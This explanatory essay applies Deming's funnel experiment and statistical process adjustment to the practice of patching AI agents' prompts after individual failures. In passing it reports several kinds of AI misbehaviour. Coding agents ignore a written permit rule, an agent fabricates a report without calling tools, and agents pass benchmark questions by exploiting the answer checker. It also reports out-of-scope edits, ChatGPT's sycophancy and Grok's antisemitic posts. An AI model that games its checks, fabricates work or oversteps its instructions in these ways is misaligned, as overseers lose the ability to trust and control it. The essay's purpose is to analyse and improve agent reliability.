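Suppose the funnel starts 10 inches to the right of the target and the errors are the six from the earlier table: +1, +2, −1, +1, −2 and +1. The first marble stops at +11, so the funnel moves 11 inches left, to −1. The second stops at +1, so the funnel moves left by half that distance, to −1.5. The next four corrections move it to −0.67, −0.75, −0.2 and −0.33.

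Someone could also leave the machine alone for n results and then correct once by their average. The remaining offset would have the same variance, but the first n items would all carry the original offset. Grubbs's rule avoids this. *The Harmonic Rule for Process Setup Adjustment with Quadratic Loss* (Trietsch, 1998) reports that Grubbs proved it gives the smallest expected squared miss at every step. If adjusting is costly, a few well-spaced corrections are better. *Process setup adjustment with quadratic loss* (2000) finds that the gaps between them should grow roughly geometrically.

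The rule assumes that nobody knows anything about the offset beforehand. On average, the first correction helps only if d is larger than s. If the machine was already on target, that correction is the same mistake as the first move under Rule 2. When records of earlier setups show how far off the machine usually starts, smaller corrections are better. If the starting offsets have the same variance as the errors, for instance, the best fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

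Grubbs's corrections shrink toward zero, so someone who follows the rule ends up leaving the process alone. This is right for a stable process that started off target but wrong for one that drifts, because after fifty results the corrections are too small to keep up with the drift.

### Dead bands

The discussion so far has treated adjustment as free. That was nearly true at the polymer plant, where a little more catalyst cost almost nothing compared with a bad batch. But resetting a machine tool can mean stopping production and paying someone to do the work, even for a small change. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins compared the two situations in 1963. Del Castillo and Göb summarise their result for a drifting process in which each adjustment has a fixed cost and the cost of being off target rises with the square of the deviation. The cheapest policy is to forecast the next result and adjust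 only when the forecast falls outside a "dead band" around the target. The operator then corrects the whole predicted deviation, and the process starts again from the target.

The limits of a dead band look like those of a control chart, but they show when being off target costs more than an adjustment, whereas Shewhart's limits show when a result is too unusual to put down to common causes. An operator might be certain that a machine has drifted and still be right to leave it alone, because adjusting it would cost more than the drift does.

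A short calculation shows how the cost sets the width. Between adjustments, the forecast follows a random walk whose steps have a variance of (1 − θ)²s². If the limits are at a distance L on either side of the target, and L is several steps wide, the forecast takes about L²/[(1 − θ)²s²] results to reach one of them. Its average squared distance from the target on the way is about L²/6. Let C be the cost of an adjustment and q the cost of each unit of squared miss. The avoidable cost per result is then about

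q·L²/6 + C·(1 − θ)²s²/L²

The first term grows as the band widens, and the second shrinks. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which happens at

L⁴ = 6·C·(1 − θ)²s²/q

The width of the band grows only with the fourth root of the cost of an adjustment, so if an adjustment costs sixteen times as much, the band should be twice as wide, and the operator adjusts a quarter as often. Suppose a fifth of each shock lasts, s is 1 unit, and one adjustment costs as much as ten misses of 1 unit. The limits are then about 1.2 units from the target, and the operator adjusts roughly once in 40 results. The variance is about a quarter higher than with the best adjustment after every result.

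Vander Wiel found the same kind of policy in a study of metal hubs made on a lathe. The operator could change the depth of the cutting tool only in steps of 0.0001 inches, and each manual change carried a fixed charge. The best strategy was to make no manual change while the estimated average diameter was near the target, and otherwise to bring the average as close to the target as the steps allowed.

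Del Castillo and Göb cite work by Jensen and Vardeman showing that a dead band is optimal even when adjustments are free, if the person making them cannot set the machine exactly. Crowder showed that the band should widen towards the end of a production run, when there is less time to recover the cost of an adjustment.

People often do not know these costs. The Wisconsin report *Choice of Repeated and Bounded* suggests choosing without them, by comparing several schemes on the squared miss each produces, how often each requires a measurement, and how long each goes between adjustments. The choice does not have to be exact. Box and Luceño (1995), in *Discrete Proportional-Integral Control with Constrained Adjustment*, found that accepting slightly more variance in the results can allow very large reductions in the amount of adjustment.

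### Adjusting by hand

All these methods rely on information that someone adjusting a dial to hit a target usually lacks. The best gain depends on θ, which takes a long record to estimate. Without an estimate, the obvious choice is to correct the whole miss, which is the worst gain in the table for a stable or slowly drifting process.

The effect of an adjustment may also be uncertain. The rule of thumb at the polymer plant was that a gallon of catalyst raised viscosity by 0.75 units, but the researchers' estimates ranged from about 1.1 to 1.5. If the true effect was 1.5, an operator who used the rule to cancel a miss would have moved the viscosity by twice the intended amount. This is a gain of 2, at which the variance of even a stable process grows without limit.

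In *Lec 20*, a lecture for an MIT course on manufacturing, Hardt (2008) described a test at a large plant, probably a mineral processing plant. A Harvard Business School professor suspected that the operators were reacting to random variation. With management's agreement, he disconnected their controls without telling them. The operators kept changing the settings, which no longer had any effect, and the variation fell. Hardt told the story from memory, without figures, and described such evidence as circumstantial.

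By contrast, the polymer operators' adjustments reduced the typical miss by about 30%. The operators were skilled, and their process wandered so much that even imperfect corrections were better than none. *Can We Adjust Our Way to Quality?* (Wheeler, 2023) says that adjustments can reduce variation when they respond to real changes in a process, and the difference between the two plants fits this.

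Control engineers also support Deming's other objection, that feedback holds a process in place without improving it. Vander Wiel and colleagues quote MacGregor, who wrote in 1988 that control strategies could be seen as "bandaids that hide things that should be improved at the process level."

The polymer plant's feedback rule would hide most of a sudden shift in the process. The shift would affect one batch in full, then shrink to about a quarter of its size in the viscosity readings, because the extra catalyst would make up for the rest. To detect these hidden shifts, the plant added a chart that summed small deviations over many batches. Using the chart, the staff found a faulty valve that left catalyst in the feed line. They also found signs of problems with heat, and an engineering study confirmed that the plant could not always transfer heat fast enough for the reaction. The staff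 reprogrammed the temperature control, which reduced the variation further, and the company began rebuilding the heat-exchange system. With the feedback rule and the chart in place, the standard deviation of viscosity fell by 35%.

Hardt at first believed that feedback could solve any problem. He came to recommend trying it last, after standard procedures, statistical monitoring and designed experiments, which he considers cheaper and more robust.

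### Three questions to ask of a process

Kramer and Box (1992), in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, used simple examples to show that the best control scheme depends on the disturbance, on how the process responds, and on the costs. Anyone deciding whether to react to a miss can start with three questions:

- Is the process on target? Leave it alone for n results and take their average. Correcting by that average leaves an offset with a variance of s²/n, so on average the correction helps only if the true offset is larger than s/√n. With 50 results that is about 0.14s, far less than a typical single miss.
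- Does it drift? Compare results that are far apart with results that are next to each other. In a stable process, the average squared difference is 2s² at any distance. In the drift model with a fifth of each shock lasting, it is 1.64s² for neighbours and 2.4s² for results twenty apart. If someone has been adjusting the process and knows the effect of each change, they can subtract those effects first, as the researchers did with the catalyst.
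- What does an adjustment cost? If it costs almost nothing, correct the lasting part of every miss. If it costs a lot, wait until the forecast leaves a dead band. The cost includes lost production and labour, and also the extra error that comes from not knowing how far a change will move the results.

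## An agent with a 5% failure rate, patched after every failure

In this hypothetical example, an agent answers requests from a shop's customers. It makes 200 runs a week and fails 5% of them. Its developer reads each failure and adds a rule to the prompt to prevent it from recurring.

If every run has the same 5% risk of failure and no run affects another, the agent fails 10 times in an average week. The standard deviation of the weekly count is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3. Shewhart's limits, three standard deviations on either side of the average, are about 1 and 19, so 7 failures in one week and 14 in the next would be unremarkable. The process is stable, but the developer adjusts it after every failure, about ten times a week.

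### Why nearly every patch seems to work

A task that failed will pass its next run 95% of the time whatever the developer adds to the prompt, even a blank line. If the developer makes ten patches a week, an average of 9.5 will appear to work, and in 60% of weeks all ten will.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for identifying rare diseases, reports a test close to this blank-line test. It removed one agent at a time from the steps after the possible diseases are ranked, so the removals could not affect the ranking. But each test ran the ranking step again with some randomness, and the share of 624 patients whose correct disease came first differed by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. In one comparison, the outcome changed for 57 patients. Anyone who studied one of those patients whose diagnosis went from wrong to right would have seen an apparent improvement from a change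 that could not have caused it.

Some of the ten weekly failures may not be failures. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, uses a language model to judge whether a run succeeded. When the judge marked the same finished runs three times, two agents' success rates moved by 1.5 and 1.9 points. People misjudge runs too. In *Count before you fix*, a developer's account of a live project, Elliot describes stopping a conversation one turn too early. The agent asks for confirmation before it sends a link, so the link had not yet appeared, and an earlier fix seemed not to have worked.

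### Running the unchanged agent ten times

A better check is for the developer to keep the prompt as it is, run the unchanged agent ten more times on the failed task, and count the failures. The count must exclude the original failure, because the developer picked the task for having failed.

| True failure rate on the task | Chance of three or more failures in ten runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 32% |
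| 30% | 62% |
| 60% | 99% |

Three or more failures are therefore good evidence that the task is harder than average for this agent. Fewer than three are weaker evidence that it is not, because the agent would also fail fewer than three times on most tasks with a 20% failure rate.

The weekly totals don't show whether failures are concentrated in one kind of request. Suppose that 1% of the runs are refunds on orders paid partly with a gift card, and that the agent fails 60% of these and 4.4% of everything else. The overall failure rate is still 5%. If requests arrive at random, the weekly count has the same average and standard deviation as it would if every request had a 5% chance of failing, so the control chart would look the same. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives each task its own probability of success and treats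 observed results as a combination of differences between tasks and luck in individual runs. Repeating the same tasks reduces only the effect of luck.

In this version of the example, gift-card refunds cause 12% of failures, so a developer who picks one failure to study has a 12% chance of picking one caused by refunds. If the developer re-runs the task ten times and it fails at least three times, the chance that refunds caused the original failure rises to about 94%.

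Re-running a task two or three times would often mislead. On the expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench*, Gemini scored 0.10 on its first two runs, which suggests a fixed obstacle, but 0.70 on the third.

Re-running each failure ten times adds 100 runs a week, half the agent's normal number. The developer also has to restore the starting conditions. If the original run issued a refund, the re-runs need a copy of the customer's account as it was before the refund. Ten runs of one request test only that wording, which is why @_rchaves_ and @andrewgardejoia recommend varying it.

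A task that keeps failing still needs a diagnosis. *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system, sorts about 1,900 moments of failure by what went wrong. In some, the agent had never received the rule or fact it needed. In others, it had the rule but lacked the context that would have triggered it, had both but did not recognise that the rule applied, or recognised the rule and did something else anyway. Adding a rule is clearly the right fix only when the agent never had the rule it needed.

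### A cure that costs as much as it saves

Suppose the developer finds the refund problem and writes a rule that fixes it completely. The failure rate falls by 0.6 percentage points, which means 1.2 fewer failures a week. Ten re-runs are enough to confirm the fix, because an agent that still failed 60% of these refunds would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing all ten.

The agent also reads the new rule on the other 198 runs of the week. If they now fail 0.6 points more often, the gain is gone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ in a failure rate p, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs about this many runs of each version:

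16 × p(1 − p)/δ² = 16 × 0.0475/0.006² ≈ 21,000

At 200 runs a week, that is two years of traffic for each version.

Published estimates for programming tasks are similar in size. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of a 500-task benchmark, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts. The same formula gives both figures if the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, since 16 × 1.5² / 2² is 9 and 16 × 1.5² / 1² is 36.

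So the developer can see the benefit within an hour but may never see the harm. About nine of the ten rules added in the first week respond to failures that had no particular cause, so those rules have nothing to fix. If each one adds 0.07 percentage points to the failure rate, or one extra failure in 1,500 runs, together they cancel the benefit of the one rule that worked.

The size of the side effects depends on the wording. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), phrases that encouraged the agent to work autonomously or asked it to clean up nearby code led to edits outside the task in 5% to 8% of runs. A side effect of that size would double the constructed agent's failure rate. The other phrases tested almost never led to such edits. Repeating the task's requirements word for word had no material effect on cost.

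Other rules do almost nothing. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) studied agents that perform an action twice, such as sending a second payment because the first has not yet appeared in the records. This happened in 22% of 216 test episodes. When the tools included a warning that repeating an action was not safe, the rate was 24%, a difference of about four episodes. Removing the documentation that explained how the records could lag behind had a much larger effect, raising the rate to 34%. However, a plain instruction to do each action exactly once did make agents more careful, so behavioural rules can work.

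A rule can also help on some bugs and harm on others. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 60.5% of cases, and in 88.5% when instructed to reproduce the bug first and then either fix it or abstain. But on 150 bugs that an earlier change had failed to fix, the model wrongly left the code alone more often with the same instruction, in 93.6% of cases instead of 77.3%. The practical loss was smaller than that increase suggests, because the model solved only 5.3% of these bugs without the instruction and 2.9% with it. The instruction did not worsen its results on ordinary bugs. The rule is probably a good one for a team with many out-of-date bug reports.

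### What many patches do to the failure rate

Let each patch shift the failure rate by m points on average, with a standard deviation of d between patches. If the shifts are independent, their averages add and so do their variances. After n patches the total shift is

nm, give or take d√n

The average part grows in proportion to n, and the random part grows only with the square root of n. They are equal when n = (d/m)². The table starts from a 5% failure rate and assumes d is 0.2 points.

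| Patches | m = −0.02 | m = 0 | m = +0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8% ± 0.6 | 5.0% ± 0.6 | 5.2% ± 0.6 |
| 50 | 4.0% ± 1.4 | 5.0% ± 1.4 | 6.0% ± 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.0% ± 2.0 | 5.0% ± 2.0 | 7.0% ± 2.0 |

Only the middle column is a random walk. The agent gets better on average in the left column and worse in the right, though chance would hide the difference for the first few weeks. An average shift of 0.02 percentage points per patch is one failure in 5,000 runs, or one every 25 weeks, which is too small to measure for a single patch. After a hundred patches, the shifts add up to an average of 2 points, enough to move a 5% failure rate to 3% or 7%.

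There is no reason to expect m to be zero or constant. It should be clearly negative while the agent still has large fixed faults, and rise as the developer removes them. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet agent with a fault much like the shoe manufacturer's bad thread. It wrote formulas using a software library that stored them as text instead of calculating them, which accounted for 84% of its failures. An automated patching program changed the agent's harness after reading a report on all the failures. The success rate on about 100 tasks the program never saw rose from 41% to 77% in one round. The next four rounds scored 81%, 80%, 84% and 80%. With 100 tasks, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points, so most of the later changes could be luck.

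The table also treats the patches as independent, an assumption that favors patching when developers patch their own patches. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, counted seven such cycles on a project where coding agents needed a permit file before they could send code to the shared repository. Agents ignored the written rule, so Meiklejohn wrote a script to block them, and then an installer because the script was optional. One version checked the files in the agent's working folder instead of the ones it was sending. Six of the seven patches fixed the previous patch. This is a single project, but it shows that repairs can cause a run of failures.

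### Rules that caused new failures

Developers' accounts of bad patches mostly rest on very few runs. Remediate Labs' *The Fix That Broke My Agent in a Different Way* describes an agent that investigates failed software builds. The agent had invented a detailed report without calling any tools, so the developer added a rule requiring it to call one particular tool before any other. On the next run, the agent called that tool ten times in a row and reached its step limit. According to the developer, the agent took the rule to apply before every later call as well as at the start. The developer then reworded the rule to tell the agent to call the tool exactly once and move on, which produced a normal run.

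The explanation fits the ten identical calls well. But the evidence is only one recorded run of each version of the prompt, which is too little to show how often the first version looped or whether the last one still does.

Elliot reports that a broad rule written to fix one failure broke two unrelated cases, and the pass rate fell from 74% to 69%. A narrower version that applied only under a stated condition brought it to 75%. Elliot does not give the number of cases. If the two broken ones explain the whole drop, there were about 40, and a score from 40 cases can have a standard error of up to 7 points. The account is a reasonable illustration of a broad rule doing damage, but the scores alone could not establish that the rule did any.

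The spreadsheet agent provides stronger evidence. Manglik and colleagues also ran a version of the patching program that could read the agent's code but received no information about its failures. Its first round of changes raised the held-out score from 41% to 80%. In the second round it told the agent to write a best estimate when unsure of a value, because an approximate answer was better than a missing one. The score fell to 58%. The agent had begun to fill in cells that should have been left empty, which caused 12 of the 13 regressions that the researchers list. A fall of 22 points on about 100 tasks implies more than 13 regressions, so the instruction may not explain all of it, but the drop is far larger than evaluation noise, the difference between scores of the same unchanged agent on the same tasks. No single failure had prompted the instruction, since the program had no information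 about failures.

Careful testing beforehand does not always catch such a line. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that the company added to its coding agent in April 2026 because a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote too much. The instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. The company withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

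Anthropic was responding to a persistent trait of the model rather than to one long answer, so this was not tampering. The rule was well founded but had a side effect that the first tests missed. Anthropic does not say how many tasks or repeat runs the 3% figure is based on. The drop could also be due to chance, since anyone who looks at many evaluations will find one that has dropped by chance, though a drop in two models makes that explanation less likely.

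The same complaints had two other causes. Anthropic had lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning in March, and in some sessions a bug was deleting its earlier reasoning on every turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Each change affected different users at different times, and at first the company had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback. Adding a rule such as "remember what you have already done" to the prompt would not have fixed the bug.

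Lines in a prompt can also do serious harm in combination. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on July 8, 2025, and that the company paused its replies that evening. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the company said it had found the cause by experimenting with the instructions, and it identified three lines. One told the chatbot not to be afraid of offending people. The other two would look harmless to most reviewers: one told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the other told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

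### Where the comparison with the funnel breaks down

Because a failed run has no size or direction, an edit has no gain, and the 41% increase under Rule 2 does not carry over to prompts. Developers also can't reliably predict whether an edit will improve or worsen the results. In the study of already-fixed bugs, telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug and then address it, without mentioning the option to abstain, lowered the share of cases in which it correctly left the code alone from 60.5% to 47.5%. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, Silver (2026) reworded a planning prompt until it solved 80% of ten tasks, then reworded it to do worse until it solved 30%. The better prompt asked the model to imagine that it was narrating a story, and the worse one simply asked for a step-by-step plan, which is an order few readers would guess. Some of the gap is certainly luck, because there were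 only ten tasks and the wordings were selected for their scores.

Moving the funnel affects every later drop, whereas a developer can write a rule that covers only one situation. A rule that begins "for orders paid partly with a gift card" is unlikely to change the agent's behaviour in other situations. This is the best argument that m can be negative, and Elliot's narrower rule is a small example. Narrow wording doesn't fully prevent side effects, because the agent still has to recognise the situation and may apply the rule too widely.

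Because rules accumulate, a bad patch keeps doing damage until someone removes it, and removing it is difficult if nobody recorded why it was added. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026) offers only guesses about what behaviour some of the odder instructions in coding agents' system prompts were meant to correct. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined 1,886 releases of five coding agents and found that their makers often changed the instructions without documenting a reason. It did not test whether the changes helped.

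Another difference favours the developer who patches. One failure can show exactly what an agent lacks, whereas one drop of the marble shows almost nothing about where the funnel should go. If an error message names a missing field, for example, the developer has little to learn from nine more runs. *ANNEAL* (2026) describes an agent that repairs its own stored description of a tool when the tool's interface changes. In a test on travel bookings, the agents met a changed flight-booking tool three times, did three unrelated tasks, and then needed the same tool on six more. After one repair, the self-repairing agent did not have the failure on any of those six. Three other agents had it every time, although they recovered by trying again and completed all the tasks. In the drift model's terms, the interface change is a shock that lasts in full, so the best response is to correct all of it at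 once.

xAI's next problem with Grok was partly of this kind. When users asked for its surname, it had none and searched the web, where it found a viral meme about its own earlier behaviour. A post by Willison (2025) records the company's patch, which told the model to trust its own knowledge about its identity instead of outside sources. The mechanism was clear from a few cases. The wording still needed another attempt, since xAI soon extended one of its new instructions with the words "even when asked."

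Finally, marble misses of the same distance are about equally bad, while an agent's failures may range from a clumsy sentence to injury. Suppose a severe failure happens once in 10,000 runs, which is about once a year for the constructed agent. Suppose also that a rule would halve that risk but raise the ordinary failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, or one extra failure every five weeks. Every two years, the rule would prevent one severe failure and add about 20 ordinary ones, so it is worth having if a severe failure is more than 20 times as bad as an ordinary one. Severe failures are too rare for anyone to establish the benefit by counting them, and waiting for ten would be indefensible.

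OpenAI acted quickly in such a case in late April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on the Sunday after the release to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous model on Monday. The prompt change reduced the problem for a day or so while the company removed its source.

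### Editing habits that resemble the funnel's rules

Prompt changes most resemble Rule 2 when the prompt controls something that can be adjusted in two directions, such as length or strictness. A developer who adds "be brief" after one long answer and "explain fully" after one short one is adjusting the current prompt in the opposite direction from the last error. If the answers were only varying around a suitable length, each instruction makes the next complaint more likely. Anthropic also lowered its default reasoning level and raised it again within five weeks, but each time it was responding to reports from many users rather than to a single failure.

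Under Rule 3, each correction starts from a fixed reference and is as large as the last miss, but in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent grants a discount it should have refused, and the developer adds a ban on all discounts. The agent then rejects a valid coupon, so the developer restores the original prompt and adds an instruction to honour any discount a customer mentions. Because each correction replaces the last and overshoots, the agent alternates between granting discounts it should refuse and refusing discounts it should grant.

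Rule 4 makes the latest result the new standard, as when a carpenter uses each board as the pattern for the next. Someone who pastes the agent's most recent answer into the prompt after each run, as the model for the next answer, is following this rule. Someone who has an agent repeatedly rewrite its prompt from the latest version, without going back to the original requirements, is following it too.

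Training can produce a similar chain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Training for a "Nerdy" personality had rewarded metaphors about such creatures, and the company then used some of the models' output as training material, which strengthened the habit. Unlike a random walk, the habit grew consistently in one direction. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as everything else. That concentration pointed to the cause, as it had with Deming's truck drivers. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding agent as a stopgap.

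The most common habit, adding an instruction to the prompt after each failure, matches none of Deming's three adjustment rules. Past changes accumulate, as they do under Rule 4, but here the side effects of the edits add up rather than the marble's own errors. If the added instructions had no side effects, patching chance failures would waste the developer's time and leave the failure rate at 5%.

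Other habits avoid the funnel's mistake. Elliot recommends recording how often a problem occurs for two weeks before designing a fix, and leaving the problem alone if it occurs only 12 times in a million sessions. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) describes a system for recognising emotions in conversations that groups failures by the component that caused them and writes a rule only for a failure that recurs. The system changes nothing after a wrong answer that it can't trace to a fault. A new rule replaces any existing rule for the same defect, and the system keeps it only if it passes a test on cases other than the ones that prompted it.

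## A customer-service agent given six reminder rules

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessX*, built a program that automatically edits an agent's harness, and scored the agent after every round of editing. In one run, the program added a reminder rule to a customer-service agent's harness in each of six consecutive rounds. The agent's score rose to 100% and then fell below its starting point.

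This editor collects the results of a whole round, with two attempts at every task, before it changes anything, while the developer in the shop example responds to single failures. The editor's approach is closer to what Deming recommended than to moving the funnel after each drop, so tampering alone does not explain what went wrong.

### One round of editing

At the start of a round, the agent attempts every task twice. The editor, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6, summarizes each task's transcripts and looks for failures with a shared cause. It then drafts one or more changes to the harness, each with a prediction of which tasks will improve and which are at risk. The same model reviews the drafts, and automatic checks accept or reject them. A run lasts up to 15 rounds but stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

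A task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. This reduces the effect of luck, because an agent that passes a task on 80% of attempts will fail it twice in a row only 4% of the time. The most important automatic check uses the same scores to reject any change that makes the agent fail a task it had solved before.

### The Telecom run

The six reminders went to an agent working on the Telecom tasks of τ³-Bench, in which it staffs a phone company's support desk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. A second language model plays the customer and operates a simulated phone. The customer might complain that mobile data has stopped working. The agent can look up the account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to find the cause and talk the customer through the fix. The agent succeeds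 if the phone works at the end.

The earlier version has 114 Telecom tasks, and each of Chen and colleagues' scores corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 114. Their agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Rounds | Change to the harness | Score at the end | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 89.5% | 102 |
| 2 to 4 | First three reminders | 100% | 114 |
| 5 and 6 | Fourth and fifth reminders | 94.7% | 108 |
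| 7 | Sixth reminder | 80.7% | 92 |
| 8 and 9 | A structural change replaces the reminders | 99.1% | 113 |

According to Chen and colleagues, the later reminders conflicted with the earlier ones, and the sixth disrupted conversations that the agent had been handling well. The editor recovered after it identified the pattern of repeated reminders and replaced them all.

The fall from 108 tasks to 92 is too large to be evaluation noise. If the two rounds had used separate samples of tasks, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, and the score fell by 14 points. Luck would produce a change that large less than once in 500 comparisons. The real noise is smaller because both rounds used the same tasks, so they did not differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure, so luck may have exaggerated the drop. But the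 recovery from 92 tasks to 113 was even larger, at more than four standard errors.

The initial rise from 102 tasks to 114 also exceeds noise, so the early reminders probably helped. The drop from 114 to 108 is less certain, because any change from a perfect score must be a drop.

These calculations do not prove that the sixth reminder caused the fall. The scoring counts an attempt as a failure if the test computer crashes or a request to the model times out, so a technical fault during round 7 could have produced the same pattern. Chen and colleagues blame the reminders and cite the transcripts as evidence. Running the agent repeatedly with and without the sixth reminder would be a more direct test, but they do not report one.

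### How the conflict got past the check

Two sensible rules can conflict. Suppose one reminder is to confirm every detail with the customer before changing anything, and another is to finish all the steps of a repair without stopping to ask. The first would keep the agent from acting too early and the second from leaving out a step, which are both common failures in these tests. But the agent cannot follow both reminders when a repair involves several changes to an account. A new reminder can conflict with any of the existing ones, so the second adds one possible conflict and the sixth adds five.

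Giving the agent two attempts per task hides this kind of damage at first. If the agent passes a task on a fraction p of its attempts, it passes at least one attempt out of two with a probability of

1 − (1 − p)²

Suppose that p starts at 95% on every task and that each conflicting reminder lowers it by 10 percentage points.

| Conflicting reminders | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
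| Single attempts that succeed | 95% | 85% | 75% | 65% | 55% |
| Tasks solved in two attempts | 99.8% | 97.8% | 93.8% | 87.8% | 79.8% |

Each reminder does the same damage, but the score falls by 2 points, then 4, then 6, then 8. Chen and colleagues attribute the check's failure to a hidden decline of this kind. If they are right, the sixth reminder may have been no worse than the fourth or fifth, but added when the agent had little reliability left.

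But a hidden decline cannot explain why the check accepted the sixth reminder. At least 16 tasks went from solved to unsolved in that round, and rerunning all the solved tasks before accepting the change would almost certainly have caught some of them.

A check that strict would also be unworkable. If the agent passes each of 114 tasks on 90% of its attempts, it has a 68% chance of failing at least one of them twice in a row, even if nobody has changed the harness. The check would therefore reject a change that only added a blank line about two times out of three.

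So the check probably did less than its description suggests. The editor's instructions support this, since they require it to begin each round by looking for tasks that got worse after the previous round's change. The experiment was also set to ignore changes of up to 5% in a single round, which could explain why the editor had recorded no regressions by round 7, although the agent had lost six tasks over the previous two rounds.

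In its round 7 review, the editor warned that all five earlier changes had been of the same kind. It approved the sixth anyway, partly because 41 of the 45 improvements it had previously predicted had happened.

That record is weaker evidence than it looks. By round 4 the agent had passed every task at least once in two attempts, so any remaining failure was a single failed attempt on a task it had also passed. If the agent passes such a task 90% of the time, it has an 81% chance of passing both attempts in the next round even if the editor changes nothing, so most of the editor's predictions for these tasks would come true anyway, just as most of the developer's patches in the shop example would seem to work. The record also covers only the tasks that the editor expected to improve, so it leaves out any harm to other tasks.

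So the editor may have been tampering after the perfect score in round 4. It had a full round of results to study, but the failures in them may have had no particular cause.

### One harness for all tasks, or several

The agent declined for longer on GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps of searching and reasoning. Using GPT-5.4, it started by answering 73.8% of 103 questions correctly. It matched that score in round 4 but never exceeded it, and after 15 rounds it had fallen to 49.5%, which is 25 fewer correct answers than at the start.

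Comparing the last round with the best one usually exaggerates a decline, because the best of many rounds was probably helped by luck. In this case the starting score was just as high, and nobody picked it for being high, so the decline is real.

In a second version of the experiment, Chen and colleagues let the editor keep several harnesses. When a change helped some questions and harmed others, the editor created a separate harness instead of rejecting the change. It then sent each group of questions to the harness that had done best on that group. The agent reached 87.4% and held that score to the end.

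This result supports the idea that rules written for different situations were interfering with each other. The remedy is also the same as in Elliot's narrower rule, which applied only under a stated condition. But the system relied on earlier results from the same group of questions to choose the right harness for a question. It sends any new question to the single harness with the best overall score, and Chen and colleagues did not test how well that works.

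### Fourteen improvements out of fifteen

Chen and colleagues tested three models on five sets of tasks, and 14 of the 15 combinations improved. The average gain was 14.5 percentage points. Telecom and GAIA were the two worst cases.

The largest gain was on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, where the small model Qwen3.5-9B went from solving 71 of 134 tasks to solving 130. One problem was that the model sometimes wrote an action into its reasoning without carrying it out. The editor added code that detects this and issues the missing action. Like better thread in the shoe factory, this change removed a fault that had affected many runs.

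The editor found a similar fault on GAIA with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the agent's web browser was returning empty pages from Wikipedia. The editor tried other kinds of change for nine rounds before writing a tool that fetches the articles directly, which raised the score from 74.8% to 79.6%. A gain of five questions could be luck, but the transcripts showed the cause clearly, and the new tool returned the full text of articles that had come back empty. The gain was not entirely sound, because the agent passed some of the questions by exploiting patterns in how the test checks answers. The editor added a safeguard against this two rounds later.

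Improvement in 14 out of 15 combinations is weak evidence by itself, because Chen and colleagues compare each starting score with the highest score in any round, so no combination could come out worse. If an unchanged agent took the same test eleven times, its first score would be the highest only about one time in eleven, so about 14 out of 15 unchanged agents would appear to improve.

The size of the gains is much better evidence. With about 100 tasks, picking the best of ten or fifteen rounds could add 6 or 7 points by luck, but nine of the combinations gained 13 points or more. Even so, the best round overstates how much the editor helped. On a set of 55 programming tasks, GPT-5.4 rose from 45.5% to 63.6% in round 3 but fell to 50.9% by round 5. The reported gain would be 18 points if someone kept the best version, but only 5 if they kept the latest.

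### Testing the gains on new tasks

Chen and colleagues measured all these gains on the same tasks the editor had used. To find out whether such changes improve an agent in general, researchers need to test it on tasks withheld from the editor.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, built a different automatic editor that also works in rounds. In ten rounds it raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The finished harness also raised the scores of three other families of models on the same tasks, by 5 to 10 points. On 500 programming tasks from another test, it solved only two more than the original harness (75.6% against 75.2%), but used 12% fewer tokens.

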